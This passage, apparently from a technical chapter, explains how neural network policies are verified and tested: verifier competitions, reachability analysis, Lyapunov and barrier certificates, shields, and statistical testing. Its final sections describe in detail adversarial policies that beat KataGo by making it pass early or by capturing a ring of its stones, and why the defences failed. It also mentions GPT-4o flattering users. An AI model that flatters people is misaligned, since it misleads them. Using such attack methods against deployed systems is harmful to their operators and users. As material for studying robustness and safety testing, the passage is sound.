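The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Networks with up to 68 million weights were manageable when only five inputs could vary, but much smaller networks with thousands of inputs often were not.

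The 94% depends on how the problems were chosen, so it does not estimate the chance of success with a new policy. Participants voted on which problems to include in the main part, and proposers often removed easy problems or chose sizes that verifiers could plausibly handle. One group had 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that small changes to an image should not change its label. The proposers deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds, and it solved 38 of the 60 in the competition. In the full collection of 60,000 problems from which these were drawn, 5% had exceeded that time limit.

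Marzari and colleagues also compare verifiers on policies trained for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The policies were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a few actions, and the properties concerned sensor noise. Bound propagation beat exact solvers by a growing margin as the number of problems increased. The survey recommends bound propagation for proving safety over whole regions and exact solvers for finding specific failures that developers can investigate.

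Language models are far beyond these methods. Most language models are transformers, but the competition's transformers for classifying images had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. In another group of problems, a language model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers checked only a small classifier with 128 hidden units that took those numbers as input. Their proofs therefore do not cover the language model.

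### How far to trust a proof

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The count per tool ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early version of a new tool whose counterexamples were corrupted by a late bug. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no such failures.

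To catch such mistakes, the competition includes problems with known answers. One set consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. Another consists of properties with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches, so any proof a verifier produces for one of them must be wrong.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the real one rounds its results in ways that can depend on the hardware and software. This can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. The organisers therefore ran the network on every claimed counterexample with a fixed version of the software. This made their decisions repeatable, but a borderline case might still give a different result on another machine. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged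 that they could not guarantee its soundness. A long-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that another program can check.

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs in $X$, and describing the right inputs can be difficult. A range for each lidar reading reasonably describes sensor noise, but no list of pixel ranges describes every camera image with a car ten metres ahead. The road image problems in the table instead use a second network, which generates an image from a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one and checks whether the estimated distance is close to the distance given to the generator. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture others.

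Policies with memory cause a similar difficulty. Their next action depends on the agent's internal state as well as the current input, so someone has to specify which internal states can occur. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods usually include states that cannot occur, so they may report a failure that no real sequence of events could cause.

### Finding all the unsafe inputs

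A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how widespread the failures are. Some methods therefore try to find the whole set

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}.$$

Developers can use this set to decide where a policy needs more training or where another controller should take over.

In the two-input example, suppose every output above 0.5 is forbidden. The possible inputs form a square with sides of length 1. The unsafe inputs, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 0.5, form two triangles in opposite corners that together cover a quarter of the square. We can find the triangles exactly because there are only two cases to consider. In a large network, the unsafe set can have an enormous number of pieces. Enumerating it exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT formula, which is generally thought to be harder than finding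 one.

An approximation is often much quicker. If we divide the square into an 8 by 8 grid, interval bounds show that 12 of the 64 cells are unsafe (apart from single points at some corners) and 44 are safe. The edges of the triangles cross the other 8. The 12 unsafe cells cover 75% of the unsafe area. A 16 by 16 grid would raise this to 87.5% but needs four times as many cells, and the number of cells grows much faster when there are more inputs.

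Marzari and colleagues give results for several methods on VCAS, a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and on a policy for LunarLander, the simulated spacecraft. PREMAP divides the input space and computes bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are probabilistic and also use random samples. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method found.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
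|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe found about 90% of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, while exact enumeration took an hour and 46 minutes. The faster result is probably good enough for a developer who wants to know roughly where a policy fails. It does not prove that the policy is safe everywhere else, because RF-ProVe missed almost 10% of the unsafe set.

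Suppose 1% of all inputs are unsafe and a method lists 90% of them. Then one input in 1,000 is unsafe but unlisted. If its inputs were spread evenly over $X$, a robot that avoided every listed input and made ten decisions a second would meet an unlisted unsafe input about once every 100 seconds.

Proving that the remaining inputs are safe requires an approximation that contains the whole unsafe set. In the grid example, this approximation consists of the 12 unsafe cells and the 8 cells on the edges. Every input outside these 20 cells is provably safe, although some inputs inside them are safe too. Methods for computing such approximations exist for neural networks, but Marzari and colleagues note that they still don't scale well to large policies.

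The size of the unsafe set also doesn't determine how often a policy will fail. A robot's actions influence what it senses next, so its inputs are not spread evenly over $X$. It might never reach a large unsafe region, or it might keep returning to a tiny one.

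## How can behaviour over many steps be guaranteed?

Suppose a verifier has proved that a robot never speeds up when an obstacle is less than a metre ahead. The robot can obey this rule at every step and still crash. If it travels at 3 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 1.5 metres to stop. To avoid the crash, it must start braking at least 1.5 metres from the obstacle, where the rule does not yet apply.

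Small errors can also add up. When $b = 1$, the trolley from the section on robust control moves by exactly the commanded amount. If each command can be off by up to 0.05, a controller that always outputs 0 can let the trolley drift 5 units in 100 steps. A controller that outputs $u = -0.618x$ keeps correcting the trolley's position, so the same errors leave it within about 0.081 of the mark in the long run. The effect of bounding the error in each decision therefore depends heavily on how actions affect later states.

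A proof about many steps has to cover the whole closed loop, so it needs a model of the environment as well as the policy.

### Following every possible state forward

Closed-loop reachability computes where the agent could be after each step:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Use bound propagation to find the range of actions the network could choose in that set.
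3. Use the model to compute a set that contains every state to which those actions could lead.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the forbidden states, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If no set overlaps the forbidden states for 50 steps, no run from the starting set can break the rule in that time.

Each set usually contains some states the agent can't reach, and we have to follow those states in the next step too, so the error can grow. Suppose the trolley starts between −1 and 1 and its controller is $u = -0.618x$. The action lies between −0.618 and 0.618. If we add the two ranges, the next position lies between −1.618 and 1.618, although the true range is −0.382 to 0.382. Adding the ranges allows combinations that never occur, such as a trolley at 1 that moves further right. After ten steps, the computed range extends 123 on either side of the mark, while the true range extends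 less than 0.0001.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the action as a formula in $x$, so that $x - 0.618x$ becomes $0.382x$. In more complicated systems, whether a proof succeeds can depend on how a formula is written. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives two algebraically equal expressions for a quantity that must not be positive. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for one expression and −5 to 0 for the other, so only the second range proves that the quantity is never positive.

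The shape used to store a set of states can also make the computed set grow while the true set shrinks. Suppose each step turns the state $(x, y)$ by 45 degrees around the origin and moves it 10% closer. A square of starting states becomes a smaller, tilted square. A program that stores only a range for $x$ and a range for $y$ must enclose it in an upright box, which is 27% wider than the original square. After ten steps, the box is 11 times as wide as the original square, while the true set has shrunk to about a third of the original width.

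Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces gives tighter results, but ten pieces per variable means 100 pieces for two variables and a million for six. Marzari and colleagues describe a representative method for neural networks, which Everett and colleagues published in 2021. Its sets also grow looser with the number of steps, and the need to split them limits the size of system it can handle. A calculation over 50 steps also doesn't cover step 51 unless one of the later sets fits entirely inside the starting set, in which case the same bounds repeat forever.

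### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the states forward. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number $V(x)$ to every state, much like a measure of energy. It is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. A common version requires it to fall by at least a fixed share $\kappa$:

$$V(x') \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x).$$

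If this condition holds for every state in a region the agent can't leave, the agent must approach the goal. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, because the next state is also in the region, where the condition holds too.

For the trolley, we can use $V = x^2$. With $u = -0.618x$, the next position is $0.382x$, so each step reduces $V$ to 0.146 of its previous value. From a distance of 10, $V$ falls from 100 to 14.6 and then to 2.1.

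Now replace the formula with a trained network. Suppose a verifier proves that for every $x$ between −10 and 10, the network's action is within 0.05 of $-0.618x$. This is a property of a single decision. Together with the model, it gives

$$|x'| \le 0.382\,|x| + 0.05.$$

A trolley that starts within 10 of the mark is within 3.87 after one step, so it stays in the range that the proof covers. Applying the inequality $n$ times shows that the distance after $n$ steps is at most $0.382^n|x_0| + 0.081$, where 0.081 is 0.05 divided by 0.618. After ten steps the trolley is within 0.082 of the mark, and it eventually stays within 0.081. This holds for every network that passes the check.

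Very close to the goal, $V$ may rise, because an error of 0.05 can be larger than the correction. Many proofs therefore exclude a small region around the goal. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition which ensures that every run starting in a larger region enters a small one and stays there.

A barrier function proves that an agent never enters a forbidden state, whether or not it approaches a goal. It is a function $h$ that is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every forbidden one. If the policy never takes the agent from a state with $h \ge 0$ to one with $h < 0$, the agent stays safe forever. For the braking robot, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed towards it, and take

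$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{6}.$$

$h$ is the distance that would be left after braking fully. At 3 metres per second and 1 metre away, $h$ is −0.5, so a crash is already unavoidable. A verifier should therefore check that the policy keeps $h$ at 0 or above, instead of checking the one-metre rule.

A control barrier function has a weaker requirement, that in every state with $h \ge 0$ at least one available action keeps $h \ge 0$. The robot's $h$ qualifies because full braking leaves $h$ unchanged.

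Engineers can work out $h$ for a braking robot by hand. For more complicated systems, they can train a neural network to serve as $h$, but then they have to prove that the network is a barrier function. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the amount of computation this proof takes is arguably the main drawback of learning $h$. The paper reduces that computation by using linear bounds like those for single decisions.

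### Training a policy together with its certificate

A given policy may have no Lyapunov function, or it may have one that nobody knows how to find. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training the policy and its Lyapunov function together.

$V$ is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere by construction, so it only remains to prove that $V$ decreases at each step. During training, a gradient-based search looks for states in a chosen box where $V$ doesn't fall enough or the next state leaves the box. The algorithm then adjusts both the policy and $V$ to remove these counterexamples. Another part of the training objective enlarges the region where the proof should work. The search may miss counterexamples, so training alone doesn't prove that none remain.

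After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks every state in the box where $V$ is below a threshold $\rho$. From each of these states, $V$ must fall by the required share and the next state must remain in the box. If the check succeeds, the system approaches the goal from all of these states. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box. When Yang and colleagues tried this with a simulated drone, their search always found counterexamples. They point out that the controller may be unable to recover from some states in such a large box.

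The drone moves in a vertical plane, and its six state variables are two position coordinates, an angle, and the rate of change of each. Verifying its controller took 1.1 hours. In a harder version, the drone has to fly at a constant height and receives only six distance readings from a lidar sensor. Another network estimates the state from these readings, so the certificate has to cover four state variables and four estimation errors. Verifying this version took 8.9 hours.

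*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that makes verification easier. Removing individual counterexamples doesn't ensure that the verifier's bounds are tight, so the method includes those bounds in the training objective. It also splits difficult regions during training and passes the pieces to the verifier. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the box.

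| System | Variables | Time to verify | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1.8 seconds | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 2.7 seconds | 8% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 49 seconds | 1% |
| Drone with partial observations | 8 | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

The boxes differ in size relative to what each machine can do, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A controller may also work in states outside the certified region. Still, the proofs for the larger systems cover a very small part of the states the researchers considered. Even the 0.1% is 164 times the volume Yang and colleagues had certified for that system. The verifier examined 12 pieces of the box for the pendulum and 2.7 billion for the drone with partial observations.

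These results are for models that advance in discrete steps. Li and colleagues worked with continuous time, which makes the proofs harder. They verified systems with two variables in about 4 seconds each, but the pole on a cart took 21 hours. For the six-variable drone, they proved in 58 hours that it never leaves a certain region, but not that it reaches its hovering position. They had no proof for a 12-variable drone that moves in three dimensions. All of the more than a million runs they simulated for it reached the goal, but longer searches could often still find states that broke the Lyapunov condition.

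The drone may still succeed when the condition is broken, since $V$ can rise briefly and then fall. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) therefore allows temporary increases if a weighted combination of the next several values is low enough. For example, the values 8, 9, 4, 5, 2 rise twice but fall over every two steps. The method adds a correction network to the value function of a policy trained with PPO or a similar algorithm. It can therefore certify policies produced by ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas joint training shapes the policy so that it can be certified.

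In 2026, Harapanahalli and colleagues extended the approach by training a controller for a drone with ten state variables in under ten minutes. They proved a property called contraction, which means that any two runs of the system get closer at an exponential rate. For example, if two trolleys use $u = -0.618x$, each step reduces the distance between them to 38% of what it was. Because runs get closer in this way, contraction is useful for following a moving target. Proving it for the drone requires checking 1,024 matrices at the corners of a set, whereas a simpler method would need to check more than $10^{30}$. The guarantee holds only while the runs stay in the verified region, and contraction in that region doesn't prove that they will stay there.

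*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) enlarges the certified region without retraining and tests this on a pendulum and a path-tracking task. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds wind to the six-variable drone, but the wind's sideways acceleration is at most 0.003, or about 0.03% of gravity if the units are metric.

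Some published guarantees have turned out to be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the software for an earlier method had skipped parts of the box for one aircraft model. Once they corrected the software, training for that model no longer worked. Li and colleagues found that in two other methods the system could not rest at the supposed goal, so the proofs of convergence were unsound.

### Random environments

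In a random environment, bad luck can make $V$ rise even under a good policy. A supermartingale certificate therefore requires only that $V$ fall on average.

Suppose a random push moves the trolley 1 unit left or right at every step, with equal probability. With $u = -0.618x$, the average of the next $x^2$ is $0.146x^2 + 1$. As long as $x^2$ is at least 2, this is at least 0.708 lower than its current value. Since $x^2$ can't be negative, it can't keep falling by that much on average forever, so with probability 1 it eventually drops below 2. From a distance of 10, this takes at most $100/0.708$, or about 141, steps on average. The bound is very loose, since the trolley usually needs only a few steps. But no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough, because a long run of pushes in the same direction can hold the trolley about 1.62 from the mark, where $x^2$ is 2.6.

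A similar argument can put an upper bound on the probability of an accident. Suppose a function $W$ is never negative, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If $W$ is 0.01 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. If the probability were higher, stopping each run when it first became unsafe would leave the average of $W$ over all runs above 0.01, but that average cannot exceed its starting value.

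*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that the value function from reinforcement learning can supply such a certificate if the reward has the right form. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends at its charging dock and 0 elsewhere, stays at the dock once it arrives, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its value is 10 at the dock, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the difference falls as the robot approaches the dock.

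The theorem assumes that the policy already achieves the property with probability 1 and in bounded average time. Someone who doesn't know whether a policy meets these assumptions can compute its value function, then check the supermartingale conditions. Abate and colleagues did so on a small grid with random movements, where they calculated the value functions exactly. A value function estimated by a network during training would contain errors, which could make the check fail even for a good policy.

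Other certificates prove that an agent reaches its target with at least a given probability and avoids unsafe states on the way. Each applies to a particular system, but *VeRecycle* (2025) describes how to recover guarantees from it after the system changes.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some requirements concern the order of events or how often they happen. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Linear temporal logic can express such rules precisely by adding operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

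Model checking can prove that a rule holds for all runs of a finite model. In one form of it, a program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events and tracks what has happened so far. The automaton for the rule "visit both offices repeatedly" needs only three states. The program then pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton and searches the pairs for a run that breaks the rule.

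The number of pairs can be very large. If a robot must visit 20 rooms in any order, the automaton has to track which ones the robot has visited, and there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible combinations. With 250 environment states, that makes about 262 million pairs. Marzari and colleagues conclude that this growth makes formal verification intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons.

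Designers can also use the automaton to define a reward for following the rule. Abate and colleagues point out that an optimal policy for such a reward may follow the rule with the highest possible probability, but that training may not produce an optimal policy. Outside finite environments, the trained policy therefore comes with no guarantee.

### Shields

All these methods either check a finished policy or train one that can be checked. A shield, by contrast, is a separate program that blocks or replaces actions that could break a rule, which guarantees that the rule holds whichever policy the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced the approach to reinforcement learning.

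For a finite model, a program can compute a shield by working backwards:

1. List all the states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a state that is not on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops changing.

In every remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent within the listed states. The shield permits only such actions. It can give the agent the permitted actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

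Alshiekh and colleagues used a water tank as one of their examples. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, gains at most 2 litres per second while its valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank may overflow before the valve can close. The backward calculation therefore removes these states, and the shield blocks the valve from opening above 94 litres.

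The designer can build the shield without knowing the reward or the exact probabilities. The model must include every next state that could affect safety, and the shield must know the current state when it acts. If the water can rise by 3 litres per second but the model leaves this out, opening the valve at 94 litres can cause an overflow, and the guarantee fails.

If the model is correct, the shield's guarantee exists before training starts and holds for every seed. It applies even to a policy with random weights, so the agent can explore without breaking the rule. But a safety shield doesn't make the policy useful. A tank controller that never opens the valve may satisfy the rule against overflowing but supply no water.

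Marzari and colleagues note that shields have so far worked mainly in small environments with discrete states. For continuous systems, engineers can use a control barrier function similarly, to replace any action that would make $h$ negative. This works well when they know $h$ exactly, as with the braking robot, but if they have to learn $h$ as a neural network, they again have to verify a network.

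### Extracting a decision tree

Another option is to train a network in the usual way, then copy its behaviour into a simpler policy that is easier to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their algorithm, VIPER, produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether $x$ is greater than 0.5.

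A tree for the trolley could have three rules: it moves 1 unit left if $x$ is above 0.5, moves 1 unit right if $x$ is below −0.5, and otherwise stays. When $x$ is above 0.5, the new position $x - 1$ is closer to the mark than $x$, and the case below −0.5 is its mirror image. The trolley therefore gets closer until it is within 0.5 of the mark, where it stays. The proof needs one case for each rule. The tree is less precise than the verified network, because the trolley can stop up to 0.5 from the mark, compared with 0.081 for the network.

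Copying a policy is hard because the copy's own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose a decision tree trained to copy a network makes a mistake in 1% of the steps along the network's usual path, and never recovers because it has no training examples from the states it then enters. Over 100 steps, it would spend an average of 37 steps off the path, compared with 1 if it could recover immediately.

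VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the states it reaches, and labels each state with the network's action. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree and repeats. It gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most according to the network's Q-values, so a small tree doesn't have to match the network where the choice matters little.

Bastani and colleagues produced a decision tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole on a cart stable. For a version of Atari Pong that gives the positions of the objects instead of an image, they proved that their tree was robust to small changes in its input. In each case the tree scored as well as the original network. The proofs apply only to the tree, so the designer has to use it in place of the network.

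Verifiers for neural networks have improved a great deal since 2018. Engineers can now prove that the small drone controllers of Yang and colleagues are stable without replacing the network with a decision tree. A tree can still be useful if people also want to read the rules.

### What the proofs depend on

A proof about the closed loop can fail in practice if the model is wrong. The proof that the trolley ends within 0.081 of the mark assumes that $b = 1$. The same calculation gives a bound of 0.13 if $b = 2$ and about 1.03 if $b = 3$. If $b = 4$, the trolley overshoots by more and more. The guarantee over time is lost even though the proof about single decisions remains correct. The network's action is still within 0.05 of $-0.618x$ as long as the trolley stays in the verified range.

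Designers can include some uncertainty in the proof, such as uncertainty about wind, or build the model from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses data to find a controller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, and a solver confirms that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a chosen region. The proof covers a smaller region than the one where the controller worked in the numerical test. But most verification methods assume that the dynamics are known or that a good approximation exists, and Marzari and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment as an open challenge.

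Methods are also hard to compare because, according to Marzari and colleagues, researchers lack standard benchmarks for verification over many steps. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes one set of Lyapunov problems, for the drone that moves in a vertical plane. The organisers accepted a version in which a small ReLU network approximates the drone's dynamics, so verifiers only have to handle ReLUs. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation. The set also covers only one kind of certificate for one machine, so it can't show how well a tool would handle random environments or temporal logic.

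Much less is possible for other kinds of policies:

- **Policies with memory.** To find out which internal states can occur, existing methods either replace the network with a finite machine or assume known dynamics, and both scale poorly.
- **Several agents.** Five agents with 250 states each have almost a trillion joint states. Checking each agent separately is much cheaper but can miss failures. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor may each be certain to step aside, and still collide because they step to the same side.
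- **Transformers.** Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier inputs, doesn't divide neatly into linear cases as a ReLU does. The length of the history also varies, which makes it harder to describe all the possible inputs.

Behaviour over many steps is even harder to guarantee for language model agents, because a proof would need a model of how people and websites respond to the agent.

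### Is a guaranteed property enough?

Someone could reply that users rarely need to know the whole policy. A passenger in an automated train wants to know that it will stop before the buffers, and doesn't care exactly when it brakes. On this view, it matters little that 512 policies may be optimal or that two seeds give different weights. If a shield keeps the tank from overflowing whichever policy is learned, the designer can know the important fact before training without predicting anything else about the policy.

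This reply is convincing when the property is simple, the model is reliable, and the property covers what the user cares about. Those conditions hold for a water tank and many industrial machines. A shield relies on the property and the model rather than the network's internals, so the size of the network matters less for a shield than for a verifier.

Choosing the right property in advance is difficult. The engineers behind the ACAS Xu example wrote a property they later decided they didn't need. The one-metre rule for the braking robot doesn't prevent crashes, although it sounds sensible. Even if OpenAI had thought to check GPT-4o for flattery, nobody could have written it as a set of forbidden states in a model, so a shield would have had nothing to enforce.

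## What do testing and interpretability show where proof is out of reach?

No proof is available for many policies, such as a chatbot that might flatter its users. Developers can still run such a policy many times, including in situations chosen to make it fail. They can also study the network itself to find out how it picks its actions.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a policy completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 such trials, this bound is about 0.1%. If the policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This probability falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, which gives the bound of $3/n$.

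Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials in a row without a failure. If each trial lasts a minute, one robot would need 5.7 years. A thousand simulated copies would need 50 hours, but the result would apply only to the simulator. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

The limit also holds only for the conditions tested. Running a deterministic policy 3,000 times from the same 30 starting positions in a deterministic simulator gives only 30 distinct trials. One-minute trials can't reveal a fault that takes an hour to build up, like the slow drift of the trolley whose controller always outputs 0. Formal methods also struggle with such faults. Marzari and colleagues note that worst-case methods tend to either miss rare events over long horizons or greatly overstate them.

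Choosing between policies by their test results can also make the chosen policy look more reliable than it is. A policy that fails in 3% of trials has a slightly under 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. But if a developer trains ten such policies, there is a 39% chance that at least one will have a clean record, and the developer will want to use that one. Clary and colleagues describe the same bias in game scores. Picking the agent with the highest single score is especially misleading because it favours agents whose scores vary a lot. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen policy again on fresh trials, which takes far fewer resources than training another one.

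### Searching for rare failures

Random trials find rare failures slowly. Suppose a robot tips over only if 20 gusts in a row come from the left, and each gust is equally likely to come from either side. A random run of 20 gusts tips the robot about once in a million runs ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). But each gust from the left makes the robot lean further, so a search that tries both directions at every step and keeps the one that causes more lean finds the failure after 40 simulated gusts.

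Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, turns the search for failures into a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent controls disturbances such as gusts or sensor noise. It earns a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and loses some reward for every unlikely disturbance it uses. It therefore looks for the most probable way the system can fail, so that engineers do not spend their time on failures that only extreme conditions would cause.

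The search can also help estimate how often a failure happens. Suppose the simulator makes 90% of gusts come from the left. The robot then tips over in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of runs. Each of these failures is $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, or about 0.0000078, times as likely under the true odds. Multiplying the two numbers gives the true failure rate, about one in a million, and 1,000 simulated runs are enough for a good estimate. This method, called importance sampling, works only if the engineer already knows the true probabilities of the disturbances and which ones matter.

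Other methods search without training anything. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for game situations where a multi-agent policy does badly. It keeps a varied collection of difficult situations and alters them to make new ones.

If other agents share the environment, the tester can train an opponent to beat the policy. The policy under test, called the victim, stays fixed, so it is part of the environment for the opponent, and the tester can use an ordinary learning algorithm to look for its weaknesses. The best-known result of this kind is in the game of Go.

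### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. It learned by playing against itself, and its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. It also runs a tree search before each move. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. By one estimate, a 2023 version is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

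In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they did not use its weights. Each opponent started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained opponent would lose every game against KataGo at superhuman strength, so the researchers first set it against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones with more search.

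The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, so the game ended while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, the opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

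The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version. The new opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits, which plays far above human level, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this opponent took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

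The opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, so the researchers had not simply trained a stronger Go program. One of them, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would be practically certain to beat anyone.

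Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws. Those games provided evidence of KataGo's strength against people who play normally, but almost no evidence about the ring positions, which rarely come up in normal play. KataGo's own estimates gave no warning either. In the games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

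Further training can also make a test result out of date. The ring attack worked on KataGo's latest network and on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. A different attack beat that earliest network but did not work well on the later two.

### Why the repairs did not hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against the new network playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the repaired versions, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

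In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's method of training on ring positions, using networks that had trained on them for much longer. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The researchers then trained new attackers against each result.

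| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, original attacker retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

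The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. A cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the same team. But several attackers needed only a small fraction of the computation used to train the network they beat, about 6% for the gift attack and under 5% for the attacker in the fourth row.

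Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on and badly against new ones, even those a person could hardly tell from the old. Wu gives a plausible reason in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the stones inside it can be safe, doomed or undecided, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Rings are rare in self-play, much like the cells of the 4 by 4 grid that the agent never enters, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. An attacker finds one of the many remaining weaknesses more or less by chance and has no reason to look for others.

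Tseng and colleagues think that training against more varied attacks, or methods that aim more directly at an unbeatable strategy, might do better. The evidence from other games is mixed. In a two-player game described in *Reinforcement Learning*, opponents trained with PPO won 90% to 96% of games against fixed policies, including policies trained against a league of opponents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that opponents trained to exploit Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, earned less and less as Solly trained for longer, down to about 0.25 units. But each of those opponents trained for only a million steps. If a trained opponent wins a certain amount, the policy can lose at least that much, and a stronger opponent might win more.

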